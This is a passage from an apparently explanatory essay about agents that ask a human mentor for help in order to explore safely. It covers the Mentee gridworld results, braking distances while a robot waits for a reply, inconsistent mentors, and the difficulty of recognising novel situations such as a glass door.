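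Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, asks more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In any computable environment, its rate of asking approaches zero, and its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor could get from the same position. Because this comparison starts from Mentee's current position, it would still hold if Mentee were already in a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee explores safely but acknowledge that it could still destroy itself by generalising wrongly when it acts alone.

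Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 cells, about a fifth of which were traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 units at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but wandered at random among the other cells. Mentee handed about 7 percent of its steps to the mentor and earned more than the mentor did, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. This supports leaving exploration to a mentor, at least one who knows every trap.

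### Can a moving robot ask in time?

These models assume that nothing changes while the agent waits for an answer. A car travelling at 6 m/s covers 12 m while a person takes two seconds to reply. If it holds its speed until the reply arrives and then brakes at 4 m/s<sup>2</sup>, it needs 16.5 m of clear road. If it starts braking when it asks, it needs only 4.5 m and can wait at a standstill, but then the brakes are acting as a backup controller. The car also has to ask while it is still in a recoverable state. Relying on a mentor therefore requires a moving robot to be able to stop or hold still safely, which a drone recovering from an impact can't do.

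In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the robot can act before it gets answers to its random questions, because it uses those answers only to improve its predictions. It has to wait for an answer only when it finds no similar case on record. Ignoring constants, their choice of ε implies about 1,000 of these waits in a million steps if one number describes the state, and about 285,000 if ten do. At five seconds per answer, the waits add 1.4 hours to 28 hours of driving in the first case and more than 16 days in the second.

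The mentor must also know what to do. Kosoy assumes that the mentor has no chance of taking a ruinous action. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but then guarantee only that the robot does about as well as that mentor. They also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. This assumption fails if one remote operator overtakes a parked van and another waits behind it. The usual error bounds for inconsistent answers grow like √*T*, which is too fast for the final reduction to work. The operator's screen must also show the relevant facts, which the Cruise staff's live view of a car with someone underneath it did not.

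It probably helps that the robot asks what the mentor would do, rather than whether its own plan is safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet may not recognize the danger when a machine proposes it.

The hardest requirement may be that the robot recognises a new situation. A corridor closed off by a clean glass door looks almost the same to a camera as an open one in which the mentor said to drive on. The measured distance between the two is close to zero, so the robot doesn't ask for help. *When to Ask for Help* describes a method that calls a person once the robot seems to be stuck, which is too late if it has already been wrecked. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major open problem. Lowering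 ε makes the robot ask more readily, but it would then ask many more questions and still not ask at the glass door. An ultrasonic sensor might help, because glass reflects sound and the sensor's readings would differ between the two corridors.
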